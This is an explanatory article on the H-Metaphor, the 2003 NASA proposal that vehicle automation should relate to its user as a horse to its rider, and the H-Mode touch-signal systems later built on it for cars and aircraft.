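# The horse-and-rider metaphor and the H-Mode concept for cooperative vehicle automation

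## The problem: automation that is either on or off

The H-Metaphor is the design idea that a person and an automated vehicle should relate to each other much as a rider and a horse do. Researchers at NASA and in Munich proposed it in 2003. Engineers then used it to build H-Mode, a family of control systems and touch signals for aircraft and cars. The people behind both wanted an alternative to the usual automation, which is either on, with the human watching, or off, with the human doing everything.

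Suppose a driver on a motorway has switched on lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane. When the car comes up beside a lorry running close to the line, the driver turns the wheel a little to get half a metre more room. In a Tesla with the 2023 Autopilot system, this switched lane centring off until the driver turned it on again. General Motors' Super Cruise also stopped, but it could resume by itself, sometimes after a lag, once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept steering and let the driver decide where in the lane the car should be. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes the four systems in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

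In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) asked 1,260 American owners of the four makes how they would drive with their systems on. Each owner watched three videos: an uneventful drive, a pass of a pickup and trailer close to the lane line, and a pass of the same pickup after it had been weaving. Ford and Nissan owners were 26% to 36% more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the video. In the two pickup videos, they were also 40% and 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. The absolute differences in hands-off driving were small because few owners in any group chose "no hands". For the weaving pickup, about one in ten Tesla and GM owners chose it, compared with one in twenty Ford and Nissan owners. The survey cannot settle whether the steering design caused these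 differences, because it recorded stated intentions from people who had picked their own cars. Most owners in all four groups believed their system stayed on while they steered, but this was untrue of the Tesla and GM systems.

Switching off does have a defence, which Mueller and colleagues report. If lane centring stays on and the driver thinks it is off, the car may make a steering correction that the driver does not expect. A clean switch at least gives one answer to the question of who is steering. IIHS came down on the other side. Its ratings ask that lane centring should not switch off when the driver steers, on the grounds that this discourages people from taking part, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). (The Tesla example is already a little historical: InsideEVs reported in 2026 that Tesla had dropped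 lane centring from its base models.)

### The control loop and the levels of driving

Steering is a loop in which the driver looks at the road, compares the car's position with where it should be, turns the wheel to reduce the difference, then sees and feels what the car did and corrects again. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) describes the control of all vehicles this way. Long interruptions break the loop, as when a driver tries to read a map in heavy traffic. Practice makes much of the work routine, but it frees only some of the driver's attention for other things. A person who is no longer acting on the task or following it is "out of the loop", and so is slow to notice and correct a fault.

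Driving involves several such loops, running at different speeds. Navigation is choosing a route. Guidance is choosing a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or staying in lane, and a trajectory for it. Control is making the continual small wheel and pedal movements that keep the car on that trajectory. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) uses the equivalent terms strategic, tactical and operational.

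Lane centring works at two levels. It holds one trajectory, the middle of the lane, and makes the wheel movements needed to follow it. Beside the lorry, the driver only wants to shift the trajectory by half a metre, but with an on/off system they can do so only by taking back all the wheel movements as well.

### What airline cockpits had shown by 2000

Airliners had this kind of automation long before cars did. In the late twentieth-century cockpit that Flemisch and colleagues describe, pilots spent much of a flight entering targets, such as a heading, an altitude or a whole route, while the automation flew the aircraft to them. Manufacturers had added these functions one after another, often with little thought for the cockpit as a whole, which the aviation researcher Earl Wiener called "one-box-at-a-time" automation. They then added the flight management system, a computer that can fly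 a stored route and land the aircraft, but some of the older functions could override it.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways of changing altitude in such a cockpit. Each belonged to a different mode, a setting that determines what the automation does with a given input. An action that is right in one mode can be wrong in another, and a pilot who is mistaken about which mode is active has mode confusion. A simple device such as a word processor changes mode only when the user changes it, but flight management systems also changed modes by themselves, for instance on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft within its speed limits. Pilots told Sarter and Woods of climbs and descents in which the automation had abandoned the vertical speed they had chosen and the rate had changed dramatically without any input from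 the crew.

A less obvious kind of mode change contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Within that range, this input also triggered a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash with the engines at idle.

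Of 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, 135 answered Sarter and Woods' questionnaire. Among them, 18% strongly agreed and 49% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. With so few replies, pilots who had been surprised may well have been overrepresented. The simulator study in the same report is stronger evidence of such confusion. Twenty airline pilots flew a mission that included an aborted take-off, and 65% did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust, so they left it engaged. Only four pilots managed the automation correctly during the aborted take-off, and one of them said he had been following the procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

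In April 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot had acted against each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration then set up a team to study highly automated airliners. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), records concern about mode awareness for every aircraft type in the study and lists "What is it doing now?" among the questions that crews commonly asked. The report also notes that these airliners generally had a better safety record than the generation before them, so the evidence does not support a return to manual flight. It does suggest that automation had moved the risk to situations where human and machine have to coordinate.

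The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this would happen a decade earlier, writing mostly about industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the human to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take over. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in a hurry can't do this. Attentive watching can't make up for it, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more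 than about half an hour. A takeover also usually comes when something has already gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than average.

Airlines coped with the help of intense, recurring training. Drivers get no such training, and in 2003 Flemisch and colleagues advised against giving this sort of automation to less trained users, but carmakers did so anyway. Volvo's Pilot Assist, for example, combines lane centring with automatic speed control. IIHS reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that the odds of drivers being disengaged from driving more than doubled after a month of using the system in a field trial. By then, they were also over twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

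### Supervising, switching and sharing

Bainbridge criticised supervisory control, in which the automation controls the vehicle and the human monitors and intervenes. When the human intervenes, control usually changes hands completely. Engineers call this traded control, in which human and machine do the same task at different times, as opposed to shared control, in which they do it at the same time. Marcano and colleagues trace the distinction to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 and class most commercial car autopilots as traded control. They say its main drawback is overtrust, with drivers failing to take back control when asked at short notice.

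A simple formula from the same review makes the contrast exact. Let *d* be the driver's steering command, *a* the automation's, and λ the automation's share of authority, a number from 0 to 1. The command that reaches the vehicle is then

*u* = λ*a* + (1 − λ)*d*

In traded control, λ, the automation's share of control, switches between 0 and 1. Shared control uses the values in between. If the driver's input is 10 degrees of steering, the automation's input is 2, and λ is 0.25, the wheels turn by 8 degrees. This formula applies literally only to steer-by-wire vehicles, where electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. On an ordinary steering column, the driver and the motor turn the same shaft, so the formula is better read as an illustration of how much influence each has.

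Some researchers want a stricter definition, such as the one Marcano and colleagues adopt. The human and the machine must both perceive and act, must work continuously on the same specific task, and must each be able to do it alone under ideal conditions. This excludes lane-departure warnings, which do not act, and anti-lock brakes, whose job no driver could do manually. It also excludes a car that controls its own speed while the driver steers, because the two are doing separate tasks. Even the Ford and Nissan designs are a weak case of sharing. Mueller and colleagues remark that most systems on the market merely allow the driver to steer, and require little beyond hands on the wheel or an occasional turn of it.

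H-Mode aims for cooperation between driver and automation. In *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors concepts*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) contrast what they call cooperative control with "either/or" automation, in which the human often leaves the control loop on switching the system on. In cooperative control, the driver and the automation act on the vehicle together and align their intentions, so that the automation responds to what the driver is trying to do. Cooperative guidance and control applies this to manoeuvres and paths as well as to steering and speed. It requires a quick way for each partner to find out what the other intends.

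### Why the wheel should push back

Touch is the obvious candidate. A conventional car provides a good deal of haptic feedback, meaning feedback through touch, force and movement, because the driver feels the tyres through the steering. Some airliners had lost this feedback. Flemisch and colleagues point to Airbus cockpits, where the main control was a simple spring-loaded stick. Its springs gave the pilot feedback only about the pilot's own input. The stick felt the same even if the other pilot was also making an input or an actuator could not follow the command.

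Sensors in the stick or steering column measure how hard the driver is pushing and in which direction, and the automation uses this to gauge the driver's intention. At the same time, a motor applies force through the same hardware, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering and how firmly, without looking at a display. A hand lever that works this way is called an active side-stick. Most of the signals are slight. Mueller and colleagues note that lane centring makes wheel movements that are too small to see but large enough to feel, and that drivers whose hands are already on the wheel tend to respond sooner and with smaller corrections.

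Getting the force right is difficult. Some lane-centring systems that stay on resist the driver so strongly that owners complain of having to fight them. A few carmakers have tried resistance that starts strong and drops quickly as the driver keeps turning. Force also conveys only a direction and a strength, so a driver who feels the wheel tug left cannot tell from the tug alone whether the system is reacting to a car in the next lane or a badly painted line.

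The steering hardware determines whether the driver or the automation has the final say when they disagree. Marcano and colleagues explain that if a shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, a driver who applies enough force can override the automation. With steer-by-wire, the software can have the final say instead. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) notes that design guidelines mostly call for the human to keep final authority.

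### What "highly automated" meant in 2008

The term "highly automated" in the older German work can mislead a present-day reader. In 2008, Flemisch and colleagues drew the division of control as a continuous scale from fully manual to fully automated, with assisted, semi-automated and highly automated regions along it. A semi-automated car automates about half of the control of its movement, either speed or steering, so adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed and the gap to the car in front, is enough. A highly automated vehicle automates more, but a human usually remains actively involved. Modern airliners qualified, as did some Japanese cars already on sale that combined adaptive cruise control with lane-keeping assistance. The person named a destination and became a passenger only at the fully automated end of the scale, in vehicles like the experimental Cybercars.

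The scale in general use today comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. Adding lane centring makes it Level 2, "partial" automation, and the driver is still as responsible for safety as in a car without these features. At Levels 3 and 4 the vehicle can do all the driving under specific circumstances, and at Level 5 it can do so everywhere. SAE reserves "high" for Level 4, which needs no human standing by within its set conditions. The Japanese cars that counted as highly automated in 2008 would therefore be Level 2 now. GM's hands-free Super Cruise is also Level 2, and its drivers still have to watch the road. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today, and what's next* (2026) gives 2028 as the planned date for a version that lets them look away.

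The German scale describes how much the human and the automation are each involved in controlling the vehicle at a given moment. SAE's levels instead classify systems by what they can do and what the driver remains responsible for. They don't distinguish systems that can steer together with the driver from those that can't. All four systems in the IIHS survey are Level 2, although two switch off when the driver turns the wheel and two stay on.

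## 2003: the proposal that a vehicle should behave like a horse

NASA published the H-Metaphor in December 2003 as a technical memorandum, a type of report it uses for preliminary or specialised work. Frank Flemisch, the first author, came from a university in Munich and did part of the work as a research associate at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. His co-authors, Catherine Adams, Sheila Conway, Ken Goodrich, Michael Palmer and Paul Schutte, worked at Langley. Flemisch and colleagues argued for an idea over nineteen pages and reported no experiment. The main text ends with the question "What do you think?" and is followed by appendices that are mostly about how to ride a horse.

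The problems in airline cockpits led the researchers to ask whether better displays would be enough or whether the automation itself had to behave differently. They thought designers needed a single picture of the whole vehicle to work from, and they proposed a horse.

### How a design metaphor works

Their precedent was the computer's desktop metaphor. Xerox devised it, Apple and others refined it, and by about 2000 almost every computer used it. Somebody who had worked at a real desk could guess that a document would go into a folder and stay there, without knowing how a disk stores files.

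A metaphor of this kind carries meaning from a source, here the office desk, to a target, here the software for handling files. Designers blend the two, leaving out parts of the source and adding features it never had. For example, computer folders can be nested to almost any depth, and users accept this even though cardboard folders can't be. Flemisch and colleagues call this freedom "plasticity" and warn against overstraining it. If the likeness becomes too weak, users can no longer guess correctly how the software works.

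They took their explanation of why those guesses matter from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design. The designer of a product has a model of how it works, and the user builds another by using it. The two normally don't meet, so the user has to learn everything from what Norman called the system image, which is the product itself and its labels, instructions and manuals. If the system image is muddled, the user ends up with the wrong model. In mode confusion, for example, the pilot's model of the automation doesn't match what the engineers built.

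A good metaphor gives users a rough model of a system before they first use it, and they refine that model with practice. It also gives engineers and training writers a shared picture of what they are making. A metaphor can serve one of these purposes without the other. For example, thinking about horses could help a team build a better car even if no driver ever heard the comparison.

### The cyclist and the mounted policeman

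Flemisch and colleagues introduce the horse with a story. A cyclist who is late for an appointment is riding through a crowded, wooded park. The cyclist doesn't know the park well and needs the map, but can't read it while steering around trees and walkers, so keeps stopping. Some way off, a policeman is moving quickly through the same crowd. He avoids the obstacles easily, even though he often turns his attention to other things and to the people around him. When the policeman comes into a clearing, the cyclist sees that he is riding a horse.

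The horse handles most of the tasks at the control level described in the previous section, and some of the guidance as well, because it avoids trees and people by instinct. That leaves the policeman free to navigate. He can feel through the saddle and the reins what the horse is doing, even while he looks elsewhere. If the horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down and search for a clear path while it tries to get him involved again. If something dangerous appears suddenly, it tries to react in time.

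In the vehicle version, the person holds an active joystick. The vehicle senses and avoids obstacles, and the person feels its movements through the stick while reading a map, talking on the radio or enjoying the view. When the vehicle detects danger or can't determine where to go, it switches to a more cautious and stable state, and the person can feel which way it is trying to lead. It also monitors how engaged the person is and brings itself to a safe state if the person has collapsed. The person can take back direct command by gripping the stick more tightly.

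The story slightly overstates the horse's advantage because it compares the horse with a bicycle, which has no automation. A passenger in a fully self-driving pod could also read the map but, unlike the policeman, could not change the pace or cut between two particular trees at will, without first switching off the automation. The case for the H-Metaphor depends on how much people want or need that control.

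Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged that others had thought of the horse before them, citing Pegasus, the flying horse of Greek myth, and two engineering projects. In 1990 Connell and Viola used the horse to motivate the internal structure of a mobile robot. In 1996 Zelenka and colleagues described a guidance system for a semi-autonomous helicopter, and "informal sources" told Flemisch's team that it was based on the same idea. Several groups were also working on sticks and steering wheels that gave cues by touch, which Flemisch and colleagues considered related to Tight Rein. The memorandum's own contribution was to use the whole relationship between rider and horse as a guide for designing the automation and the controls together.

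### Reins, legs and voice

A rider controls a horse with the reins, legs, seat, shifts of weight and a few words such as "Whoa". Some of these signals are continuous, like the light pressure that fine-tunes a turn, and others are discrete, like the quick double squeeze of the calves that takes a walking horse into a trot. After the squeeze, the rider only has to maintain the gait. The horse communicates mostly through movements that the rider feels, and less through sounds and posture, such as holding one ear forward and one back when it is listening to the rider. Flemisch and colleagues wanted a similar mixture in a vehicle, with small continuous forces for fine corrections and distinct signals for bigger changes, such as starting a manoeuvre or handing over the lead.

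A joystick can't sense a rider's legs. The memorandum concedes that using an active side-stick is more like driving a horse-drawn cart than riding a horse. A cart driver has no bodily contact with the horse and uses reins, a whip and the voice, plus a brake on most larger carts.

The rein is the remaining link between driver and horse, and good carriage drivers communicate a lot through it. The German National Equestrian Federation, whose driving manual Flemisch and colleagues quote, asks for a "soft, steady, elastic connection" between the driver's hand and the horse's mouth. The horse seeks this contact, the driver provides it, and each can feel the other move through the rein. The equivalent in a vehicle is a stick that always carries a little force, so that the person can feel the automation working even when nothing needs correcting.

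To turn a carriage left, the manual tells the driver to twist the hand and let out a little of the right rein, rather than pull the left one. This gives the horse room to bend left, so the driver allows the turn more than forces it. The equivalent in a car would be to approach a junction with the automation already pressing gently to the left, then ease off one's own resistance to let the car turn. Flemisch and colleagues don't work out that example, but they suggest that a decrease in force could serve as a signal just as an increase could. They also admit that the manual describes refined sport driving. Most people who use horses for work pull the left rein to go left.

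### Tight rein and loose rein

On a tight rein, the rider controls the horse directly, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse has more autonomy for a while, and the rider attends to something else. The memorandum's examples are Native Americans hunting buffalo and cowboys roping cattle. Because these riders are still in the saddle, they feel the horse's stride and can correct the horse or shorten the reins at any moment.

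H-Mode took its two original settings from this. In Tight Rein, the human steers directly and the automation assists lightly. In Loose Rein, the automation does most of the controlling, while the human stays in touch and can redirect it. Letting go became possible only with Secured Rein, which was added later. Flemisch and colleagues suggested that a person might move from Loose Rein to Tight Rein by taking a firm grip, much as a rider gathers up the reins. For other changes of control, they suggested a discrete signal combined with more or less force, or a movement that leads into a particular manoeuvre.

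The rule for failures is modelled on the way a horse slows down when it is unsure. Without direction from a user, the vehicle should look for a safe condition, for example by stopping. The memorandum uses "transparency of will" to mean that if the vehicle has good cause to depart from what the user wants, the user should be able to sense how serious the situation is and what the vehicle proposes to do about it.

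Carmakers were taking a different approach. In *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, a March 2006 lecture, Norman described a Honda system that steered a drifting car back towards its lane. The engineers worried that drivers would stop paying attention, so the system applied only 80% of the steering force needed. If the driver added nothing, it beeped, and if the driver still did nothing, it switched itself off, whereas a horse keeps watching where it is going when its rider is inattentive. Norman pointed out that this was the most dangerous moment for the system to switch off.

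Flemisch and colleagues extended the comparison to groups of vehicles. Horses tend to follow one another, and cars might similarly travel between cities in a close "herd", each managing its own spacing and merging. The researchers were wary of a "destructive stampede", because many simple vehicles reacting to one another can produce behaviour that nobody planned.

### Horse, car and airliner compared

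The last appendix compares three kinds of transport. The conventional vehicle is a twentieth-century car without cruise control, and the conventionally automated vehicle is an airliner of the same period. The remaining column covers horses and the vehicles that engineers might build on their model. The main entries, slightly reworded, are these:

| | Conventional vehicle | Conventional automation | Horse or H-inspired vehicle |
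|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of communication | Mainly one-way | Mainly one-way, some two-way | Mainly two-way |
| Redundancy in the interaction | Low | Medium | High |
| Importance of vision for guidance | High | High | Medium |
| Negotiation of different wills | None | Hidden and brittle, "either/or" | Open and fluid |
| Who is in the physical loop | Human | Human or automation, for each axis of movement | Both at once |

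Redundancy here means that the same message arrives by more than one route. A rider can feel a horse hesitate and also see it in the horse's ears. "Negotiation of different wills" applies when the two parties want different things. An ordinary car has no goals of its own, so there is nothing to negotiate. An autopilot has targets, but the pilot has to work out what they are, and a disagreement ends with one side or the other in control. Such a disagreement can lead to a crash, as it did at Nagoya, where the crew and the autopilot acted against each other. A horse that doesn't want to cross a stream shows its reluctance before it reaches the water, and the rider can insist, coax it or look for a bridge.

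The table's weakness is its last column, which groups a real animal with machines that nobody had yet built, so the same entries describe the horse but are only aims for the vehicle. Flemisch and colleagues say that such a list can give only general hints. To understand the differences properly, they suggest riding a motorcycle, driving a car with cruise control and riding a horse.

### What the memorandum left open

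The 2003 proposal left open whether Tight Rein and Loose Rein should be two distinct modes or the ends of a continuum. On a real horse they may well be a continuum, since a rider can take up the reins by any amount. A continuum would let a driver take a little more control without a sudden change in how the car responds, but a driver somewhere in the middle might not know how much the automation is contributing. Distinct modes are easier to name and display, but they bring back the risk of mode confusion.

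In the memorandum, Flemisch and colleagues also left open whether human and machine should ever contribute equally. They considered a "teeter-totter" characteristic, which would prevent an equal split or make it difficult, so that one partner always had the lead. The formula from the previous section shows why a designer might want this. Suppose the automation's share λ is 0.5 and, to avoid an obstacle straight ahead, the driver steers 10 degrees to the left while the automation steers 10 degrees to the right. The combined command is zero, and the car hits the obstacle. With λ at 0.2, the combined command is 6 degrees to the left, so the car at least turns. But a teeter-totter also makes the change of lead more abrupt, and abrupt changes were one of the problems with on/off automation.

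The proposal also left longer-term adaptation unresolved. Horses learn from their riders and form bonds with them over years, whereas with a conventional vehicle only the human adapts. Flemisch and colleagues thought a vehicle might eventually do something similar, but advised engineers to get the direct physical interaction right first. They hoped this interaction would grow into a standard "language", much the same in cars and aircraft because one person might use both. *Prospective Engineering of Vehicle Automation with Design Metaphors* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2007) described H-Mode as such a language of touch and other signals.

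### Does the comparison hold?

Horses bolt, shy at harmless objects and sometimes throw their riders. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge this with the story of Bellerophon, whom Pegasus threw to the ground for wanting to fly too high. They reply that the vehicle should play the role of a good, well-trained horse, not replicate a horse or have the temperament of some horses.

That reply is fair, since every design metaphor leaves things out, but it overlooks how much an engineer has to build. A horse trainer starts with an animal that can already see, keep its footing and avoid trees, while an engineer has to create those abilities. Flemisch and colleagues accepted that a vehicle must be more than minimally capable, intelligent and reliable, or it could "go lame" or buck. They thought existing technology was good enough for first trials, especially in well-structured settings. For more complex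 settings, they listed areas that still needed work, including sensing, acting on uncertain information and proving that the software is reliable.

Flemisch and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that people trust horses with their lives on dangerous ground, even though horses showed only a modest ability to learn associations in maze and pattern tests. They concluded that engineers should concentrate on the narrow range of situations that matter for immediate safety and not try to build human-like intelligence.

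Idealising the horse is risky, because a driver who believes a car is as infallible as the idealised horse will look away from the road more than is safe. *The horse teaches its successor to drive itself*, an IO+ column on automated driving, claims that a horse will never run into a tree or an abyss, even if the rider tries to make it. But the memorandum explains that a running horse can't see obstacles directly in front of its feet and relies partly on what it saw several strides earlier.

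Training is a harder problem, because riding takes a lot of it and the skill that H-Mode depends on seems to come late. The Horse's *Gaze, Posture Help Riders Move Smoothly With Horses* describes experiments on a riding simulator. When the researchers interfered with riders' vision, or put foam under their seats, legs or feet to dull their sense of position, skilled riders kept their coordination and posture better than novices. Olivier, one of the researchers, said that using the hands on the reins to get information from the horse seemed to be a particular sign of an expert. If the same is true of an active side-stick, beginners will get the least from it.

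Learning to use such a vehicle may not take as much training as learning to handle a horse, because engineers can choose signals that are simpler and stronger than a horse's. Flemisch and colleagues also note that many cart drivers reached an acceptable standard through informal instruction and trial and error. They aimed for ease of use but did not promise a vehicle that needs no training or vigilance. This is a difficulty for cars, because they also warned against giving cockpit automation to less trained users.

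Another objection is that most drivers have never ridden a horse, whereas the desktop metaphor worked partly because its users had desks. Flemisch and colleagues answer that the horse is the best example of transport with non-human intelligence, and that people in almost any culture can understand it. People who have never ridden can probably make the simplest inferences, such as that the vehicle will try not to hit a tree and that a firmer hand gives more control, but they don't know the feel of a rein. Flemisch and colleagues call this overall quality of an interaction its "Gestalt" and say that one can experience it by riding or driving real horses, which tends to support the objection. The metaphor could still help the engineers, who can take riding lessons, but their customers would have to learn the stick like any other control.

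In 2003, no experiments had tested whether people find such a vehicle easy to understand. Flemisch, Goodrich and Conway gave preliminary results from a simple version of H-Mode in *At the crossroads of manually controlled and automated transport* (2005).

The horse can also be a model for a vehicle that drives without an attentive human. Science News' *How understanding horses could inspire more trustworthy robots* reports on Eakta Jain, a roboticist at the University of Florida who spent a year's sabbatical among horses. Horses that carry a rider home through the fog remind Jain of Level 5, full autonomy. "You trust them with your life," she says. The IO+ columnist compares a Level 4 system to the horse that pulled the cart while the carter slept in the hay. Flemisch and colleagues had explicitly ruled out a vehicle that would routinely operate without a human. Because the metaphor fits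 both the alert rider and the sleeping carter, the reason for preferring the rider has to come from evidence about people and automation, such as Bainbridge's argument that operators' skills fade and they lose track of what the system is doing.

Traditionally, the rider was clearly responsible for the horse. The Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times. The IO+ columnist remarks that if a horse runs away into a china shop, the rider can't blame the horse farm for the damage. That principle fits a driver who is always in touch with the controls, but it fits less well when the car is responsible for avoiding some obstacles, because the manufacturer decided how it does so.

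### What Norman endorsed and doubted

The memorandum draws on Norman's idea of the system image and also quotes a 1990 paper in which he argued that the problem with automation was poor feedback and interaction, and that the solution would need more automation along with a "proper form of human communication". Shortly before Norman's next book came out, Ergoweb reported that he considered this observation as relevant as when he wrote it.

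The book, Norman's *The Design of Future Things* (2007), also uses the horse. *A Summary of "Chapter 3: Natural Interaction"* (2011), written by a reader of the book, describes Norman's use of riding as a good example of interaction between intelligent agents. A tight rein shifts power to the rider, while a loose rein shifts it to the horse, though the rider can still guide the horse with voice and heels. Another reader's review, *Norman's Design of Future Things* (2013), mentions that the rider can sometimes be asleep, which goes further than Loose Rein did in 2003.

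Norman liked the horse comparison because he thought automation could not be what many researchers wanted, a team player like a good colleague. In his view, real conversation needs common ground, the shared knowledge and experience that people and machines don't have. Experientia's *Donald Norman on the design of future things* quotes the draft of his first chapter, where he suggests treating machines "somewhat as we do interaction with animals". Each side is intelligent in its own way and understands the situation differently, and each sometimes has to obey the other. This is close to the relationship that Flemisch and colleagues wanted, and it depends less on what the machine can understand.

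Norman also shared their preference for signals that people can grasp without words. In the 2006 lecture, he praised the aircraft control stick that vibrates when the wings are about to lose lift. He contrasted this with an autopilot on an aircraft losing fuel from one side. The autopilot compensates for the growing imbalance without any sign of trouble until it reaches its limit and stops, whereas a human pilot would have mentioned the problem earlier. An active side-stick might signal the imbalance by touch, since the person holding it would feel it press harder and harder to one side.

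Norman's doubts were about partial automation in general. In his lecture, he described a friend who was driving near San Diego with adaptive cruise control on. The traffic had been slow for so long that the friend forgot the system was on. When he took his exit, the road in front was clear, and the car accelerated to motorway speed on the ramp. Norman concluded that automation should do a whole job well or not attempt it, because accidents happen when a job is only partly automated. In the abstract of a keynote lecture, *The Design of Future Things: Cautious Cars*, he called partial automation potentially "confusing, frustrating and dangerous", and proposed using technology to augment people's abilities instead. H-Mode is the kind of partial automation he was worried about. Its defenders could answer that he objected to systems that take over and then give up control, and that he asked for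 much the same thing they did, continual awareness of what the other party is doing.

The two views are harder to reconcile on whether a machine should infer its user's intentions. According to the summary of his third chapter, Norman thought that machines should not try to predict what their users will do next. The predictions may be wrong, and acting on them makes the machine itself unpredictable, because the user has to guess what it has predicted. Flemisch and colleagues listed inferring human intentions among the technologies that H-inspired vehicles would need, and imagined vehicles that adjusted their expectations to each operator over time. A car that has learned one driver's habits may suit that driver well, but anyone who borrows it will find it harder to predict.

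## 2004 to 2012: the first trials and the aircraft version at NASA

The first vehicle with H-Mode was simulated and moved along a single line. NASA researchers ran the first trials with it, which Flemisch and colleagues reported in 2005. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), where Flemisch worked by then, later extended the trials. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues (2006) describe them in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept* and design a version for aircraft.

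Participants used an active side-stick to start and stop the vehicle, keep a set distance behind another vehicle, and switch between Tight Rein and Loose Rein. They also did a side task while following and while changing modes, because real drivers and pilots can seldom give their full attention to controlling the vehicle.

In the vehicle-following task, triangles on a display marked zones of rising risk and rectangles marked serious danger. The automation's zones could differ from the participant's, and in a situation labelled "Ice" the two had different goals. For example, the participant might see danger only within 10 metres of the vehicle in front, while the automation is set to stay 20 metres back. The participant pushes the stick forward to close the gap, the automation pushes it back, and they have to find a compromise by feel. This was close to the simplest possible case of the open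 negotiation in the 2003 memorandum.

### A person playing the automation

The theatre technique let the team try out the automation before programming it. A colleague sat behind a curtain and played parts of the automation by hand, using a second side-stick electronically linked to the participant's. The technique adapts the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person operates a machine that the participant believes is real, but these participants knew about the colleague from the start. The curtain was open during training and closed during the usability assessments.

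The technique makes changes easy. If a participant expects the stick to push back harder, the colleague can do that on the next run without anyone rewriting software. But the colleague may sense hesitation or guess at intentions in ways that software can't, so a signal that works well in the theatre could fail on a machine. The team partly guarded against this by also programming selected signals into a prototype and testing it.

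A core group worked out the signals in the theatre and refined them with other team members before outside users arrived. Those users answered interview questions, showed in the theatre what they would expect the vehicle to do, and tried it without training. The team then taught them the intended signals and had them assess both the theatre version and the prototype. Afterwards, the designers changed the signals to better match what the users had expected.

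Goodrich and colleagues report that the users accepted the metaphor overall and grasped intuitively what such a vehicle could do. Apart from a few glitches, the signals matched most of their expectations. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The group was small, though "broadly representative", and a method that fits the design to its users' expectations tends to produce a good match. A vehicle that only speeds up and slows down is also much easier to understand than one that steers.

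### The first touch signals

The trials produced a draft vocabulary for the side-stick:

- A vibration, nicknamed "Alive", carried information about both the danger and the degree of automation.
- The stick pushed the person's hand back, away from danger.
- A double tick signalled a wish for a step change in distance or speed.
- To hand over to Loose Rein, the person led the vehicle into the manoeuvre they wanted and then relaxed their hand, gave a separate "yes" signal, or did both.
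- To take over in Tight Rein, the person gripped the stick firmly, adding a "no" signal if necessary.
- In Loose Rein, the person could fine-tune the automation's targets without taking over.

There were also rules for whose wishes took priority when the two disagreed.

Relaxing the hand is the most horse-like of these signals and also the most ambiguous. Goodrich and colleagues note that a horse can infer from a slack rein that its driver is disengaged. A slack hand on the stick could therefore mean that the person is handing over control on purpose or has stopped paying attention. Leading the vehicle into a manoeuvre first makes the intention clearer, and a separate "yes" makes it clearer still but adds another signal to learn. Gripping has a similar problem, because startled people may tighten their hands without having decided anything.

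### The aircraft design

NASA moved on to a vehicle in two dimensions, and by 2006 had a simulated light aircraft flying around a small airport. Airliners had separate controls for manual flight, the autopilot and the flight management system, and using the flight management system required pilots to translate places into codes. Goodrich and colleagues cite American Airlines flight 965, which crashed near Cali in Colombia after its crew mistakenly entered a waypoint unrelated to their route. Goodrich's team wanted the pilot to point at a place instead of typing its name, and to use the same stick, speed lever and displays for everything from manual flying to automatic landing.

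Inner-loop control sits between the stick and the aircraft. It is essentially a fly-by-wire autopilot, in which electronics carry the commands to the control surfaces. The stick's position sets the flight path, and the inner loop makes all the rapid adjustments needed to follow it while keeping the aircraft within safe limits. Goodrich and colleagues compare it to a horse's hind brain, spinal cord and voluntary muscles, which control where each foot goes without direction from the rider.

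The H-inspired automation sits above this. Its situation assessment function combines live weather and traffic information with stored maps of terrain and airways, and also accounts for what the pilot is doing. In Loose Rein, the automation plans a path and moves the stick to follow it. For obstacle avoidance, the team was trying potential-field guidance, which steers the aircraft as if obstacles repelled it and its goal attracted it. This method is simple and fairly predictable, which matters if the pilot is to understand the aircraft by feel.

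The interaction manager interprets the forces that the pilot applies and handles transitions between Tight Rein and Loose Rein. A firm, sustained push in Loose Rein normally brings the aircraft into Tight Rein, while a light push only adjusts the current task. The pilot and the automation also have a few signals with fixed meanings: "yes", "no", a more emphatic "NO", "I am unsure" and "I want your attention". In 2006 the team had not decided whether the pilot should give these through the stick or with buttons.

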